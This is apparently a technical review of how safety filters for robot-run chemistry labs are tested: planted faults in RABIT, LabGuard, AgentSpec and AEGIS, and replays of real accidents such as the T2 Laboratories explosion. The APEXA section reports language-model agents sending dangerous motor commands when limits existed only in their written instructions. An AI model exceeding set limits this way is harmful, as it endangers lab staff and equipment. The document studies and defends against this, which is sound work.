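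Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (2024), took their rules from three sources. They searched three months of recorded commands for regular patterns, such as a door always opening before the arm reaches in. They asked the laboratory's researchers what worried them, and were told about collisions and an overheated hotplate. They also looked for checks that programmers had already written into their scripts. When the recorded patterns conflicted with the researchers' safety criteria, they followed the criteria. That was sensible, because what people usually do may reflect habit as much as safety.

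The result was eleven general rules, meant for most self-driving laboratories:

1. The arm may enter a device only if its door is open.
2. A door may not close while the arm is inside.
3. The arm may move only to an unoccupied place.
4. The arm may pick something up only if it is holding nothing.
5. A device that heats, stirs or shakes may run only with a container in it.
6. That container may not be empty.
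7. A transfer between two containers requires both to be unstoppered.
8. The source must contain something, and the destination must have room.
9. A device with a door may start only with the door closed.
10. The door must stay closed while the device runs.
11. Settings such as temperature and stirring speed may not exceed preset limits.

Four custom rules apply only to the Hein Lab. A container must hold a solid before anyone adds liquid. It may go into the centrifuge only if it holds both solid and liquid, it has a stopper, and a red dot on the centrifuge faces north, presumably so that the slot is where the arm reaches for it.

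Only rule 11 would do much to protect the small reactor. Most of the others prevent collisions, spills and wasted runs, and none of them accounts for how much heat a reaction gives off.

RABIT attaches two kinds of condition to each action. A precondition must hold beforehand, and a postcondition must hold afterwards. Suppose a script tells the arm to reach into the dosing device. RABIT then works through these steps:

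1. It checks the precondition that the door is open. If the door is closed, it stops the experiment and raises an alert.
2. If a simulator is available, it checks the arm's whole path for collisions. Without one, it checks only that the destination is free.
3. It works out the state it expects afterwards, in which the arm is inside the device.
4. It sends the command to the arm.
5. It asks the devices for their actual state. If this differs from the expected state, it reports a malfunction and stops.

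Many filters lack the last step and only check commands beforehand, so they can't detect that a door motor has jammed. RABIT can, provided the door reports its position. It stops the experiment after any alert because the laboratory asked for this, but Wattoo and colleagues admit that stopping can be dangerous, for example if the arm is left holding a volatile substance.

The researchers tested RABIT first in a simulator of the laboratory's arm, with simple boxes added for the other devices, then in a mock laboratory with two cheaper robot arms and instruments made of cardboard or toys, and finally in the real laboratory. Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a page from the research group behind RABIT, lists the steps of the mock experiments. In one experiment, an arm puts a vial into the dosing device, the door closes, the device adds a substance, the door opens again, and the arm takes the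 vial to the shaker. If a programmer deletes the second "open door" step, the arm hits the door.

In controlled tests in the simulator and the mock laboratory, the researchers deliberately broke every rule, and RABIT caught every violation. For instance, they sent an arm into a closed dosing device and into the rack that holds the vials. Tests like these would expose a deleted rule, but not necessarily a slightly wrong limit, because that takes a test close to the limit. The researchers left the devices' built-in protections and the scripts' own checks switched on, so they were testing RABIT in combination with them.

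### Sixteen faulty scripts

When testers break rules they wrote themselves, the test is fairly easy because they know what the filter looks for. For a harder test, the researchers asked a collaborator to act as an inexperienced programmer and introduce bugs into the scripts for the mock laboratory. The collaborator could add, delete, reorder or change commands but could not move anything by hand.

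The collaborator made 16 potentially unsafe changes. RABIT detected 8 of them at first and 12 after the researchers modified it. With the simulator running alongside, it detected 13. It raised no false alarms in any test.

RABIT caught every mistake with the dosing device's door, but four other kinds of mistake got past it.

| Planted fault | What happened | Why RABIT missed it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
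| One arm moves to where the other is standing | The arms collide | They have no shared coordinate system | Keep the arms apart in time or space |
| The script never picks up the vial | The experiment continues without it | Nothing senses whether the gripper is holding anything | A pressure sensor or camera, not yet fitted |
| A stored height changes from 0.10 to 0.08 | A vial in the gripper hits the platform and breaks | RABIT counted only the arm's own length | Add the held object to the arm's dimensions |
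| The target is too high to reach | The arm skips the move without an error | RABIT did not notice the missing move | Check the whole path in the simulator |

The researchers first tried to prevent the collision between arms by converting both arms' positions to one coordinate system. The converted positions were off by 3 cm on average, too much for two arms reaching into the same rack of vials. They therefore either let only one arm move at a time, treating the parked arm as a fixed box, or divided the space with an imaginary wall that neither arm may cross. Both methods make the laboratory safer but limit the work the two arms can do together.

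RABIT could not detect the missing vial because the mock arm had no sensor to measure whether its gripper was holding anything. With such a sensor, a script that skips the pick-up should fail at the next step, because RABIT's rules allow the arm to put an object down only if it is holding one.

Wattoo and colleagues show with an example why a skipped move is dangerous. An arm is supposed to go from A to C by way of B because an obstacle blocks the direct line, but a typing error turns B into a point the arm cannot reach. One of the mock arms silently ignored such commands, so it would go straight from A to C and hit the obstacle. The other reported an error and stopped. When the researchers replayed this fault in the simulator, RABIT raised an alarm, which appears to be the thirteenth detection.

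*Alpha* (2026) also tested unreachable targets, among other faults planted in robots controlled by language models. In its simulated trials, safety violations occurred only when the planted fault was an unreachable target. The results show why a tester has to decide what counts as one event. In some runs, a single continuous violation lasted 301 simulation steps and set off 62 separate readings. A tester who counted readings would report 62 violations instead of one.

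RABIT caught all of the most severe bugs. Its severity table, which counts only 12 detections, shows that it caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment and the one that could have broken glassware. It also caught four of the six that could have damaged the platform, the walls or the racks, but only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals. These results describe RABIT after the repairs.

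### Errors in setting up the filter

For these tests, the researchers made sure that RABIT's configuration files contained no deliberate errors. The files list the devices, their locations and the commands they accept. A small pilot study showed that it is easy to make mistakes in these files.

One Hein Lab researcher had half an hour of training and then spent about three hours describing the equipment and adding a custom rule. Finding and correcting the mistakes took about four more hours before the first experiment could run. The researcher had typed a minus sign instead of a plus in a location's coordinates, and errors in the file format made RABIT misinterpret some device information. Once the configuration was right, RABIT detected every unsafe action the researcher tried, including a pick-up point set too low and a dose too large for the vial. The researcher said setting it up without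 help would have been impossible.

A configuration file should have its own mutation tests, because a wrong sign in it is as bad as a wrong limit in a rule. A program can flip the sign of each coordinate in turn, swap two devices or delete one, and check after each change whether any test fails. Better still, the filter can exit at startup if the file appears to place a device inside a wall.

In the pilot, the participant's equipment had more than one command for moving the arm and two for dosing liquid, but RABIT accepts only one command for each action, so the participant had to choose. As another planted fault, a tester should write a script that uses a command the participant did not choose and see whether the filter stops it.

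### How much the detection rates show

RABIT's detection rate rose from 50% to 75% and then 81% on the same 16 bugs. The first figure measures how well RABIT caught bugs that its developers had not yet repaired it against. Before the later tests, the developers had seen which bugs got through, so the rate should have risen, and the later figures are weak evidence of how well RABIT would catch other bugs.

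The sample is also small. If the 16 bugs were a random sample of all the bugs that programmers make, the exact 95% confidence interval for RABIT's detection rate, based on 13 of 16 caught, would run from about 54% to 96%. At a true rate of 54%, RABIT would catch 13 or more of 16 bugs only about 2.5% of the time, and at 96% it would catch 13 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. For the original 8 of 16, the interval would run from about 25% to 75%.

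Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because the bugs were not a random sample. One collaborator invented them while pretending to be a beginner, and several were of the same few kinds. Counting three versions of a door mistake as three independent successes overstates the sample size. The collaborator could change only the scripts, so the 16 bugs included no drifting thermometer, delayed command or vial moved by hand. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating the rate as the likelihood of detecting unsafe behaviour in practice.

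RABIT raised no false alarms in the tests, which is good news for the people who work with it, because false alarms can lead people to stop using safety equipment. Staff at the Berlinguette Lab, another laboratory at the same university, told the researchers that they had stopped using safety sensors because of possible false alarms and malfunctions. But RABIT's users can't calculate a false-alarm rate without knowing how many safe commands it checked.

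The simulator that caught the thirteenth bug also slows commands down. RABIT added about 0.03 seconds (1.5%) to a command without the simulator and about two seconds with it, enough to more than double the running time. The researchers attributed most of this delay to the simulator's graphical display and planned to bypass the display. Until then, a laboratory that switches the simulator off to save time should expect RABIT to catch 12 of the planted bugs rather than 13.

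A better estimate would need new bugs after each round of repairs. The people who write them should not know how the filter works, and some bugs should come from the laboratory's own error logs. If the true rate is near 80%, about 60 new bugs would narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points either side. That is a lot for one laboratory to invent, but several laboratories could share their bugs. The results should also list every attempt, because a tester can always find a reason to discard an unfavorable one. *Alpha* similarly accounts for all 169 attempts in its pilot records.

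### Tests since RABIT

The RABIT group does not seem to have published a larger test since 2024. The closest later work is from Argonne National Laboratory. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that analyses X-ray data and can also move motors. Before any motor command goes out, software checks the limit switches, the permitted range, and the move's size, speed and duration.

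The researchers wrote 50 dangerous scenarios and gave each to four language models, for a total of 200 trials. With the software checks in place, no dangerous command reached the simulated motor controller. When the same rules appeared only in the models' written instructions, 15 got through. Nine of these were very large single moves, and four went outside the permitted range. This is good evidence for enforcing limits in software rather than through written instructions to a model.

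The zero result is much weaker evidence that the limits are right. Tripathi and colleagues say that it holds "by construction". Their scenarios define a move of more than half the motor's range as dangerous, and one of the checks refuses exactly such moves, so the test isn't independent of the rule. Running the scenarios on four models also adds little, because the checks are the same each time. And since refusal is the right answer in every scenario, a program that blocked all commands would score just as well. Adding fifty safe moves, some just inside the limits, would have made the result more informative.

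Other groups are working on the sensors that RABIT lacked. In *Chemist Eye*, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a model that interprets images to monitor a laboratory with three mobile robots. On data from the laboratory, the model scored 88% at spotting possible hazards and 95% at deciding what to do about them. Such a camera system might detect that a gripper is empty. It would also make mistakes, so a laboratory should test it with planted faults too, for example by covering the lens or putting an empty vial where a full one should be.

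*AEGIS* (2026) checks the protocols of pipetting robots and monitors the robots as they run. *LabGuard* was tested at runtime only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues plan to test their proposed framework with planted faults, to measure whether the filter contains the faults and helps the laboratory recover, and how much it slows the work. They would also log refused commands separately from device retries, so that a refusal by the filter isn't mistaken for a broken pump.

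## Turning written safety guidance into executable rules

Laboratories usually have safety manuals, data sheets and operating procedures to draw rules from, but these were written for people who can fill in what a sentence leaves out. A chemist who reads "never mix bleach with acid" knows that the bottle marked NaOCl contains bleach, that rinsing an acidic flask with it counts as mixing, and that even a small amount is too much. Somebody has to add this information before a filter can use the rule.

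Language models can now draft such rules quickly. Several recent studies have measured how often the drafts are wrong, though few concern laboratories.

### One sentence, six fields

*LabGuard* translates each written rule into a form with six fields, and a fixed program turns the form into a check. One of its examples is a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. Together they release chlorine, a poisonous gas. The table shows the six entries, with a hypothetical mistake for each.

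| Field | Entry | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility | The translator files it as a storage rule, so the filter never checks a pour |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | The stock list says "bleach", and nothing links the two names |
| Actions | Pour, transfer, mix | The pump's command is "dose", so the check never runs |
| Condition | The destination may not already contain an incompatible substance | The rule checks the source bottle instead |
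| Severity | High | The translator enters "low", and staff overlook the violation in the log |
| Response | Block | The translator enters "modify", and the filter halves the dose, which still releases chlorine |

This rule has no number, but many rules need one that the written guidance doesn't supply. The standard chemical label warning "Keep away from heat" gives no temperature, and "Add B slowly" could mean 5 mL/min or 0.5 mL/min. A language model can fill the gap with a plausible figure, and a reader can't tell from the finished rule whether that figure was measured or guessed. It is safer to have the model leave the number blank unless it can cite a source.

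*LabGuard*'s program rejects a form if it has a missing field, a substance the program can't identify or a condition the program has no check for. This keeps malformed rules out of the filter, but the hazard has no rule until somebody repairs the form. No language model runs while the robot is working, so people can inspect the finished rules beforehand, for example with the decision tables and solvers described earlier.

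The compatibility check also depends on a registry of chemicals. It treats two substances as incompatible only if the registry entry for at least one of them lists the other. Even if a translator fills in all six fields correctly, the check will still allow the acid to be mixed with the bleach if neither entry lists the other.

### Mistakes in machine-written rules

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) describe a rule language for AI agents in which every rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. They wrote rules by hand, then used OpenAI's o1 model to generate rules for three kinds of agent: one that runs computer code, a household robot and a self-driving car. For the first two, they gave o1 a tenth of the dangerous cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code and 95.56% of the robot's dangerous tasks. For the car, they gave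 o1 no examples, and its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

The individual mistakes are more useful to a laboratory than the percentages, because most have an obvious laboratory equivalent. The equivalents below are invented.

| Part of the rule | What o1's rule did | Laboratory counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Failed to recognise that a kettle of wine is unsafe to heat | The filter allows heating of a bottle recorded only as "mobile phase", which is mostly flammable solvent |
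| Scope | Applied the 30 km/h limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane | The dosing limit covers one of the reactor's two pumps |
| Condition | Did not check whether the robot was picking up a lighted candle | A rule about carrying hot flasks never checks the temperature |
| Condition | Banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant | The filter refuses every addition of acid |
| Response | Stopped the car abruptly for any obstacle within five metres | The robot halts with an open beaker of acid in its gripper |

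The code rules that o1 wrote to protect sensitive files also sometimes covered only the files named in its examples. A laboratory that shows a model three incompatible pairs may likewise get a rule that covers only those three. Wang and colleagues blame the ban on pouring on a vague instruction, which told the model not to pour liquids "to prevent unsafe results". They recommend more precise wording, so the manual needs correcting as well as the rules.

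*AgentSpec* reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the robot, but the two labels appear to be swapped. Precision normally means the share of a filter's interventions that were justified, and recall means the share of dangerous cases that it stopped. The paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is recall. The arithmetic suggests the same mistake. Of 250 dangerous tasks, 25 served as examples, which leaves 225 for the test. If the rules stopped 215 of them, the share is 95.56%. If they also stopped 88 safe tasks, 215 of 303 interventions were justified, which is 70.96%.

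On that reading, the rules missed ten dangerous tasks and blocked many safe ones. If the published labels are taken literally, the rules missed nearly three in ten dangerous tasks. The two readings imply very different risks for people working in the lab, and raw counts would have shown which one is correct. *NOMOS* (2026), a later study of machine-written rules for AI agents, repeats the percentages with the original labels.

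The handwritten rules did better than o1's. They stopped every hazardous task in the robot test, while the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. The o1 model dates from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. It is harder to say how often each kind of mistake occurs, because *NOMOS* identifies no system among those it compares that counts the types of defect in machine-written rules or has an independent checker score the violations.

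### Translation errors and gaps in the format

*LabGuard* offers a way to separate two reasons why a translated rule set misses a hazard. It started from 203 rules: 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from hazard statements in PubChem (a public database of chemicals), 50 that experts had written for robot controllers, and 20 from reference works on chemical safety. It reworded these to get 812 examples and filled in the six fields for each. Five reviewers with backgrounds in chemistry or robotics checked every rule and rewording, and a label was kept if at least three agreed.

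The researchers then built several sets of checks and ran each on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe. One set came from the human-written labels, so its results show how well the format can work when the translation is as good as the reviewers could make it.

| Source of the checks | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Unsafe scenarios missed | False alarms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 63 | 1 |
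| Simple text patterns | 34 | 36 | 9 |
| Best machine translations | 41 | 29 | 7 |
| Human-written labels | 54 | 16 | 4 |

Every set of checks missed the same 16 scenarios, because the format had no suitable check for them. The machine translations therefore caught 41 of the 54 scenarios within reach, and their 29 misses split into two groups:

29 missed = 13 translation errors + 16 gaps in the format.

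A better model, or a chemist who corrects the fields, might recover 13 of the misses but cannot recover the other 16. *LabGuard* lists the tracking of heat-producing reactions among the missing checks, and catching the cold-reactor accident requires that check. A laboratory that responded to all 29 misses by buying a better language model would still have no protection against a build-up of unreacted B.

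The ratio of 13 to 16 applies only to these scenarios, which the researchers chose. A set with more heat-producing reactions would have made the gap in the format look larger. The first row of the table also shows that the scoring counted seven unsafe scenarios as caught even with no safety layer, so the checks may not be responsible for every catch in the other rows.

The filter also raised four false alarms in 30 safe scenarios (13%) with the human-written labels. Since the translation was right by the reviewers' standard, the cause must be something else, perhaps the checks, the registry or the labels themselves.

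*LabGuard* also tested its translator on unfamiliar writing by training it on three of the four sources and testing it on the fourth. The score for how closely the translated conditions resembled the human ones fell from 87.5% on a random split of the examples to 20.4%, though another table in the paper gives 36.7% for what appears to be the same test. The share of unsafe scenarios caught fell only from 58.6% to 58.2%.

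*LabGuard* attributes this to the importance of knowing when a rule applies. Once the translator has picked the right actions, the fixed checks and the registry supply much of the rest. That is plausible for the acid and the bleach, but the scenarios may also be too easy to reveal a bad condition. If a translator turns a limit of 60 °C into 80 °C, only a scenario with a temperature between the two would expose the mistake. Translated rules therefore need the same tests on either side of each limit as handwritten ones.

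### The fall from 39.5% to 23.8%

*LabGuard* reports a fall in unsafe events between two percentages, both from laboratories with filters. The first is for rules translated by a small general-purpose language model without special training, and the second is for the full system. The fall is therefore not a comparison between a laboratory without a filter and one with a filter.

| Translator | Episodes with an unsafe event |
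|---|---|
| Small model, no special training | 39.5% |
| Simple text patterns | 34.2% |
| Large model, no special training | 32.4% |
| Small model, trained on the examples | 28.7% |
| The same, with its output restricted to valid forms | 26.3% |
| Full system, which also uses text patterns to find substances | 23.8% |

The untrained small model is a weak baseline because it did worse than simple text patterns. The full system beat it by about 16 percentage points, but beat the text patterns by only about 10. Results varied considerably between the four held-out sources, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points for the full system. The comparison supports the claim that training a translator on laboratory rules helps, but it does not measure how many accidents a filter prevents, because it includes no results without a filter.

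The researchers also ran the full system live in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory, where it checked the actions of a robot trained on about 50 demonstrations per task. It intervened in less than 0.5% of control steps. The robot's success rate rose slightly or moderately on all 14 tasks, though most of the gains were smaller than the spread between repeated runs. These results are reasonable evidence that the checks don't hinder the robot's work.

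The violation rate in these runs, 0.2 to 0.6 per episode, is weak evidence that the rules make the robot safer, because the safety layer itself recorded the violations. The layer can't log events it doesn't detect, so one with fewer checks could record fewer violations. The robot without the layer had no way to record violations, so the rates with and without it can't be compared directly.

In a separate pouring test, the researchers scored every run afterwards, including those without the layer. With the layer, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. The main text describes the scoring as independent, but according to an appendix it used the same compiled checks as the filter, so it was not independent of the filter. Collisions also fell, from 1.9 to 0.5 per episode, which would be better evidence if the simulator counted them without using the checks.

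The translated rules may not account for most of the pouring result. The most effective single component was a filter that limits the speed and position of the robot's joints. On its own, it cut violations to 0.9 per episode, and its limits were fixed in the software rather than translated from a manual. The stress tests and the live runs both took place entirely in simulation.

### Rules, a model, or both

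A laboratory can also leave its rules in English and have a language model apply them to each script. *AEGIS* does this for the Opentrons OT-2, an inexpensive pipetting robot. Before a run, the model receives 22 written rules, a guide to the robot's commands and the script to be executed. It checks the script against each rule in turn, lists any wells where the script breaks one, and gives a verdict. This avoids having to fit each rule into six fields, but it leaves no formal rule for a solver to check, and the model has to interpret the English again for every script.

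The rules protect the validity of biological tests. One of them requires a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and the no-template control, a well that should contain no DNA. If the script reuses the tip, the control may come out positive and ruin the experiment, but no one would be injured. A script that poured acid into bleach could comply with every rule about tips and dilutions, so the results provide little evidence about chemical safety. However, they show how written rules and a language model can make up for each other's weaknesses.

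The researchers collected 24 scripts. They took 11 from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library as correct examples, and planted one error in each of the other 13, such as a missing ingredient or a dilution series in the wrong direction. Two of the tutorials turned out to reuse a tip where they shouldn't, so the researchers relabeled them as faulty. The benchmark then had 15 faulty scripts and 9 correct ones.

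The main score is F1, which combines faults found (TP), faults missed (FN) and false alarms (FP):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

It reaches 1 only when a checker finds every fault and raises no false alarms. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published scores using this formula, and the last row is a calculation added for comparison.

| Checker | Faulty scripts found (of 15) | Sound scripts flagged (of 9) | Adjusted F1 |
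|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone, as text patterns | 10 | 2 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4o alone | 15 | 8 | 0.789 |
| Claude Opus 4 alone | 15 | 3 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4o with the rules | 15 | 2 | 0.938 |
| Best three models with the rules | 15 | 1 | 0.968 |
| Flag every script | 15 | 9 | 0.769 |

The last row, a program that rejects everything, makes the middling scores easier to judge. GPT-4o without the rules scores 0.789, barely higher than that program, and rejects eight of the nine sound scripts. The rules alone score lower than the program, though they would be far less annoying to use.

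The text patterns missed four faults that require following the program from one part to another. For example, a loop may reuse a tip because of a default setting that doesn't appear in the loop. The models could follow the code, but without the rules most of them objected to far too much. The rules gave them a definite list of things to look for, and with that list an open-weight model, which a laboratory can run on its own hardware, did as well as the best commercial ones. Most of the models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may need the list less. Claude Opus 4's score is an early hint of this.

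The perfect detection rate shows only that the model can apply known rules, because each planted error broke one of the 22 rules and the model was given the list. *AEGIS* calls the benchmark a test of rule coverage and does not claim that the system can find errors of an unforeseen kind. The number of scripts is also small. Even if they were a random sample, finding all 15 faults would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 18%, at 95% confidence. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which applies written security rules to the software tools of AI agents, similarly says that agreement with its own benchmark doesn't establish that the rules are complete. It says future tests should include scenarios by independent authors.

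### Errors in the answer key

Two of the 11 tutorials in *AEGIS* each contained a real error, even though they came from the robot's manufacturer, a source one would expect to be reliable. Under the original labels, a model would lose marks for correctly noticing these errors, and the best configurations would have scored about 0.90 instead of 0.97.

A wrong label in a safety filter's test set can lead to a less safe filter. If the answer key lists a dangerous dose as safe, the test counts the filter's correct refusal as a false alarm. A programmer may then loosen the rule until the filter accepts the dangerous dose.

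People often find label errors by reviewing the cases where a checker disagrees with the answer key. This is efficient, but it can only raise the checker's score, and it misses cases where the checker and the key make the same mistake. A laboratory should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree, preferably with a chemist who hasn't seen the filter's verdicts.

Some disagreements come from the scoring method. A program that compares texts may treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different conditions, as *LabGuard* points out. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) measured this effect in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. They translated 714 sentences about who may use which data, taken from the requirements for software such as a health-record system. Only 44.5% of the translations matched the human labels exactly,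 but 95.7% passed when the researchers judged whether each one kept the meaning of its sentence. A simpler translator had almost the same exact-match score, 44.7%, but only 90.3% of its translations kept the meaning, so exact matching did not show which system was better.

Habib and colleagues also found 18 sentences whose human labels were too broad. One sentence let patients view their upcoming appointments, but its label let them view all appointments. A translator that copied the label perfectly would have granted more access than the author intended.

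### Translating the rule back

Getting a model to produce rules that run is fairly easy. When Habib and colleagues restricted their model's output to a fixed grammar, the share of translations that compiled rose from 95.5% to 100%, but exact matches rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) reports that, of the access policies its system accepted, 95.3% compiled. The resulting rules passed 98.9% of negative tests but only 82.2% of positive ones. The system generates both the rules and the tests, so a misreading of the original sentence could appear in both.

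Checks on a rule's structure miss most errors in its meaning. In one experiment, researchers altered 120 correct rules so that each gave broader access than the sentence it was based on allowed, for example to a patient's whole record instead of an identification number. Structural checks caught 11 of the altered rules, or 9.2%.

Habib and colleagues therefore added a back-translation. A program writes each finished rule as a plain English sentence, and a language model compares it with the original. If the two differ, a person looks at both. This caught 109 of the 120 altered rules. On the system's own translations, back-translation and a few simple checks sent 75 of the 714 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 real errors. When a model from a different family made the comparison instead, 24 of the errors were caught. Using both models left four undetected.

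For the acid and the bleach, the sentence might read: "Block a pour, transfer or mix if the destination contains a substance that the registry lists as incompatible with hydrochloric acid." A chemist can quickly see that "dose" is missing from the list of actions, which is much harder to notice in a file of codes and brackets.

The method is weaker at finding omissions. The judge decides whether the original sentence states the rule, but a sentence may contain several rules, so a correct rule passes even if another is missing. Three of the five errors that got past the checks were lost conditions. Suppose a manual says to dose B only if the stirrer is running and the flask is warm, and the model produces a rule that requires only the stirrer to be running. The judge can pass this rule because everything in it is in the sentence, but the rule would allow B to be dosed into a cold flask. The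 reviewer should therefore also check the original sentence for parts that no rule covers.

A prohibition that loses its condition blocks too much, like the ban on all pouring. Losing the condition on a permission is worse in a laboratory, because the rule then allows too much.

A condition can also be lost after translation because the software that enforces the rules cannot check it. In the access-control study, 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) lost conditions this way. The software would have granted these permissions at all times, for example letting a student register after registration had closed. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter version that leaves such permissions out and lists them for another program to handle. In a test of 390 requests, the stricter version refused 23 that the first version had granted.

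A laboratory has the same choice if its manual says to dose B only while the blades are moving liquid, but the reactor has no torque sensor to confirm that they are. If the translator drops the condition, the filter will allow B into an unstirred flask. If the translator leaves out the permission to dose B, a filter that refuses by default will block B until somebody fits the sensor.

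## Replaying past chemical accidents

In an accident replay, a tester turns the investigation report of a real accident back into commands and readings, runs them through the filter, and checks whether and when the filter would have intervened. Planted faults and scripted scenarios only cover what somebody thinks of, and even *LabGuard*'s hundred scenarios came from its researchers rather than from accident records. Real accidents include combinations of events that no tester would have planted, and they happened independently of the filter's design.

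### How a report becomes a test

The tester first writes down the accident as a sequence of commands and states. For the German accident of 1993, the sequence is to add caustic soda while the agitator stands still, heat the batch with steam, and then start the agitator.

Next, the tester marks the last point at which refusing a command would have prevented the harm. In this accident, that point is the command to start the agitator. The vessel is already full of unreacted material by then, but while the agitator is off, people still have time to work out what to do with it.

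The tester then runs the sequence through the filter. Under the small reactor's original four rules, if the last agitator command was "off", the stirrer rule refuses the caustic soda well before the last useful moment. If somebody had switched the agitator on and it had then tripped, the record would still show "on" and the filter would allow the dose. It would also allow the restart, because no rule covers it. Accident reports often leave such details open, so the tester should run every plausible version and publish all the results, including unfavourable ones.

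A refusal takes effect at once, but an alarm works only if somebody has time to act on it. The tester can calculate the margin as

margin = t_last − t_filter − t_response,

where t_last is the last moment at which action would still help, t_filter is when the filter reacts, and t_response is how long the equipment or the people then need. If the filter raises an alarm five minutes before the last useful moment and opening a backup water valve takes eight, the margin is minus three minutes and the accident still happens.

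As with planted faults, each replay also needs a control run, the same sequence without the fault, which the filter should allow.

To score a replay, the tester asks four questions in order:

1. Could the filter represent the hazard?
2. Did it see the relevant command or reading?
3. Did a rule fire?
4. Did the rule fire in time?

The first question answered "no" shows what needs repair, which a score of "caught" or "missed" would not. If the filter cannot represent the hazard, it needs a new entry in its laboratory state or a more expressive rule language. If it never received the command, it needs a sensor or a connection. If no rule fired, somebody has to write or correct one. If the rule fired too late, it needs an earlier limit or a faster response.

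### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a gasoline additive in a 2,450-gallon (9,300-litre) reactor. On 19 December 2007 the reactor exploded, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) puts the explosion at the equivalent of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies.

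The first step of the process gave off heat, and T2 relied on a water jacket to remove it. The Board concluded that the cooling was insufficient and that the temperature kept rising until a second, more energetic reaction began between one of the raw materials and the solvent. Because the operator died in the explosion, parts of this timeline are based on the written procedure and are marked "likely".

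| Time or temperature | Event | What a command filter could have done |
|---|---|---|
| About 7:30 am | Operator begins the batch, and a colleague loads one ingredient by hand | Check the planned batch size, but not the hand loading |
| About 11:00 am | Operator starts the heating | Refuse, if it had evidence of a cooling fault |
| 99 °C | Operator likely starts the mixer | Refuse, though the reaction may already have begun |
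| 149 °C | Operator likely turns the heating off | Nothing to refuse |
| 182 °C | Operator likely starts the cooling | Nothing to refuse |
| 1:23 pm | Operator has a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem | Raise an alarm |
| Above 199 °C | The second reaction begins | Nothing useful |
| 1:33 pm | The reactor bursts | Nothing useful |

The heating command at 11:00 am, more than two and a half hours before the explosion, was therefore the last command whose refusal would clearly have helped. After that, the reaction heated itself, and the operator's remaining commands were ones a filter should allow.

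A rule for that moment might be "Do not heat until a test has shown that cooling water reaches the jacket." Whether it would have blocked the heating depends on what was wrong with the cooling, which the Board could not establish. The Board lists several faults, any one of which could have disabled the cooling. If the supply valve had already stuck shut, or the drain valve had already stuck open, a good test at 11:00 would have found the fault. If a valve failed only when the cooling started, or mineral scale came loose and blocked the pipe during the run, the test would have missed it. The test would also have missed scale on the jacket wall that was slowing the flow of heat, because the water would still have flowed. Nobody knows how likely each fault was, so the replay can't give a probability that the rule would have worked.

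A temperature rule would probably have fired at T2, but it would have helped less than one might expect. The filter could represent a limit of, say, 190 °C, and the control system displayed the temperature. No command had set the temperature to 190 °C, so the filter would have had nothing to refuse, and after an alarm the operator would still have had to find cooling water. T2 had no backup source immediately available, and the procedures in use at the time, unlike earlier ones, had no emergency instructions for loss of cooling. Several process alarms did sound that day.

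Once the second reaction was under way, even an instant response would have come too late. In the Board's tests in small sealed cells, the temperature rose at up to 1,300 °C a minute and the pressure at about 2,200 bar a minute. At that rate, the pressure would reach the reactor's rated limit of 41 bar in just over a second.

An evacuation alarm might still have saved lives. Two of the dead were in the control room, about 15 metres from the reactor, and the other two were leaving the reactor area. One owner told a worker that he expected a fire, but none of the employees understood that the reactor could explode. A replay should therefore score the loss of the reactor and the loss of life separately, because the last moment when an alarm could prevent each is different.

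T2 had also scaled up twice. Its chemist developed the process in a one-litre glass reactor that sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling. The production reactor held over 9,000 times as much. If the two reactors had the same shape, each litre in the larger one would have had only about a twenty-first as much wall through which to lose heat. In July 2005, T2 increased its batch size by a third, starting with Batch 42, and the Board found no record of any further analysis.

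A rule that refuses any batch larger than the previous maximum would have refused Batch 42, more than two years before the accident. But T2 then made 133 batches at the larger size before the one that exploded. A tester who labels those runs safe because nothing blew up would count 133 false alarms. Yet the refusals were right if the same weak cooling and second reaction threatened every one of those runs, so a run's outcome is a poor test of whether the rule should have refused it. The smaller size wasn't safe either, since the reaction had already run away in Batch 5. A stricter rule, requiring a hazard review before any production, would have refused all 175 batches. One of T2's consultants had identified the need for a HAZOP, but the Board found no evidence that T2 ever did one.

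The owners probably did not know about the second reaction, and this was the most important gap in their knowledge. The chemist ran about 110 test batches and reported that none went above 193 °C, about six degrees below the point where the second reaction starts. The Board found a hint of this reaction in a 1960 patent, but no published information specifically about the reactive hazards of making the additive. T2 could still have written a cautious rule forbidding any temperature higher than anyone had tested. The limit would then have been 193 °C, which was just low enough, partly by luck.

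No command filter could have fixed most of the other causes. T2 did no preventive maintenance on its cooling system and ran parts until they failed. The system also had no second water line. A filter might have required proof of cooling, but it could not have added that line. The reactor's pressure relief opened at 400 pounds per square inch, and the Board calculated that a setting of 75 would probably have vented the first reaction and prevented the second. Neither owner had worked with reactive processes before.

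### Texas Tech, 2010

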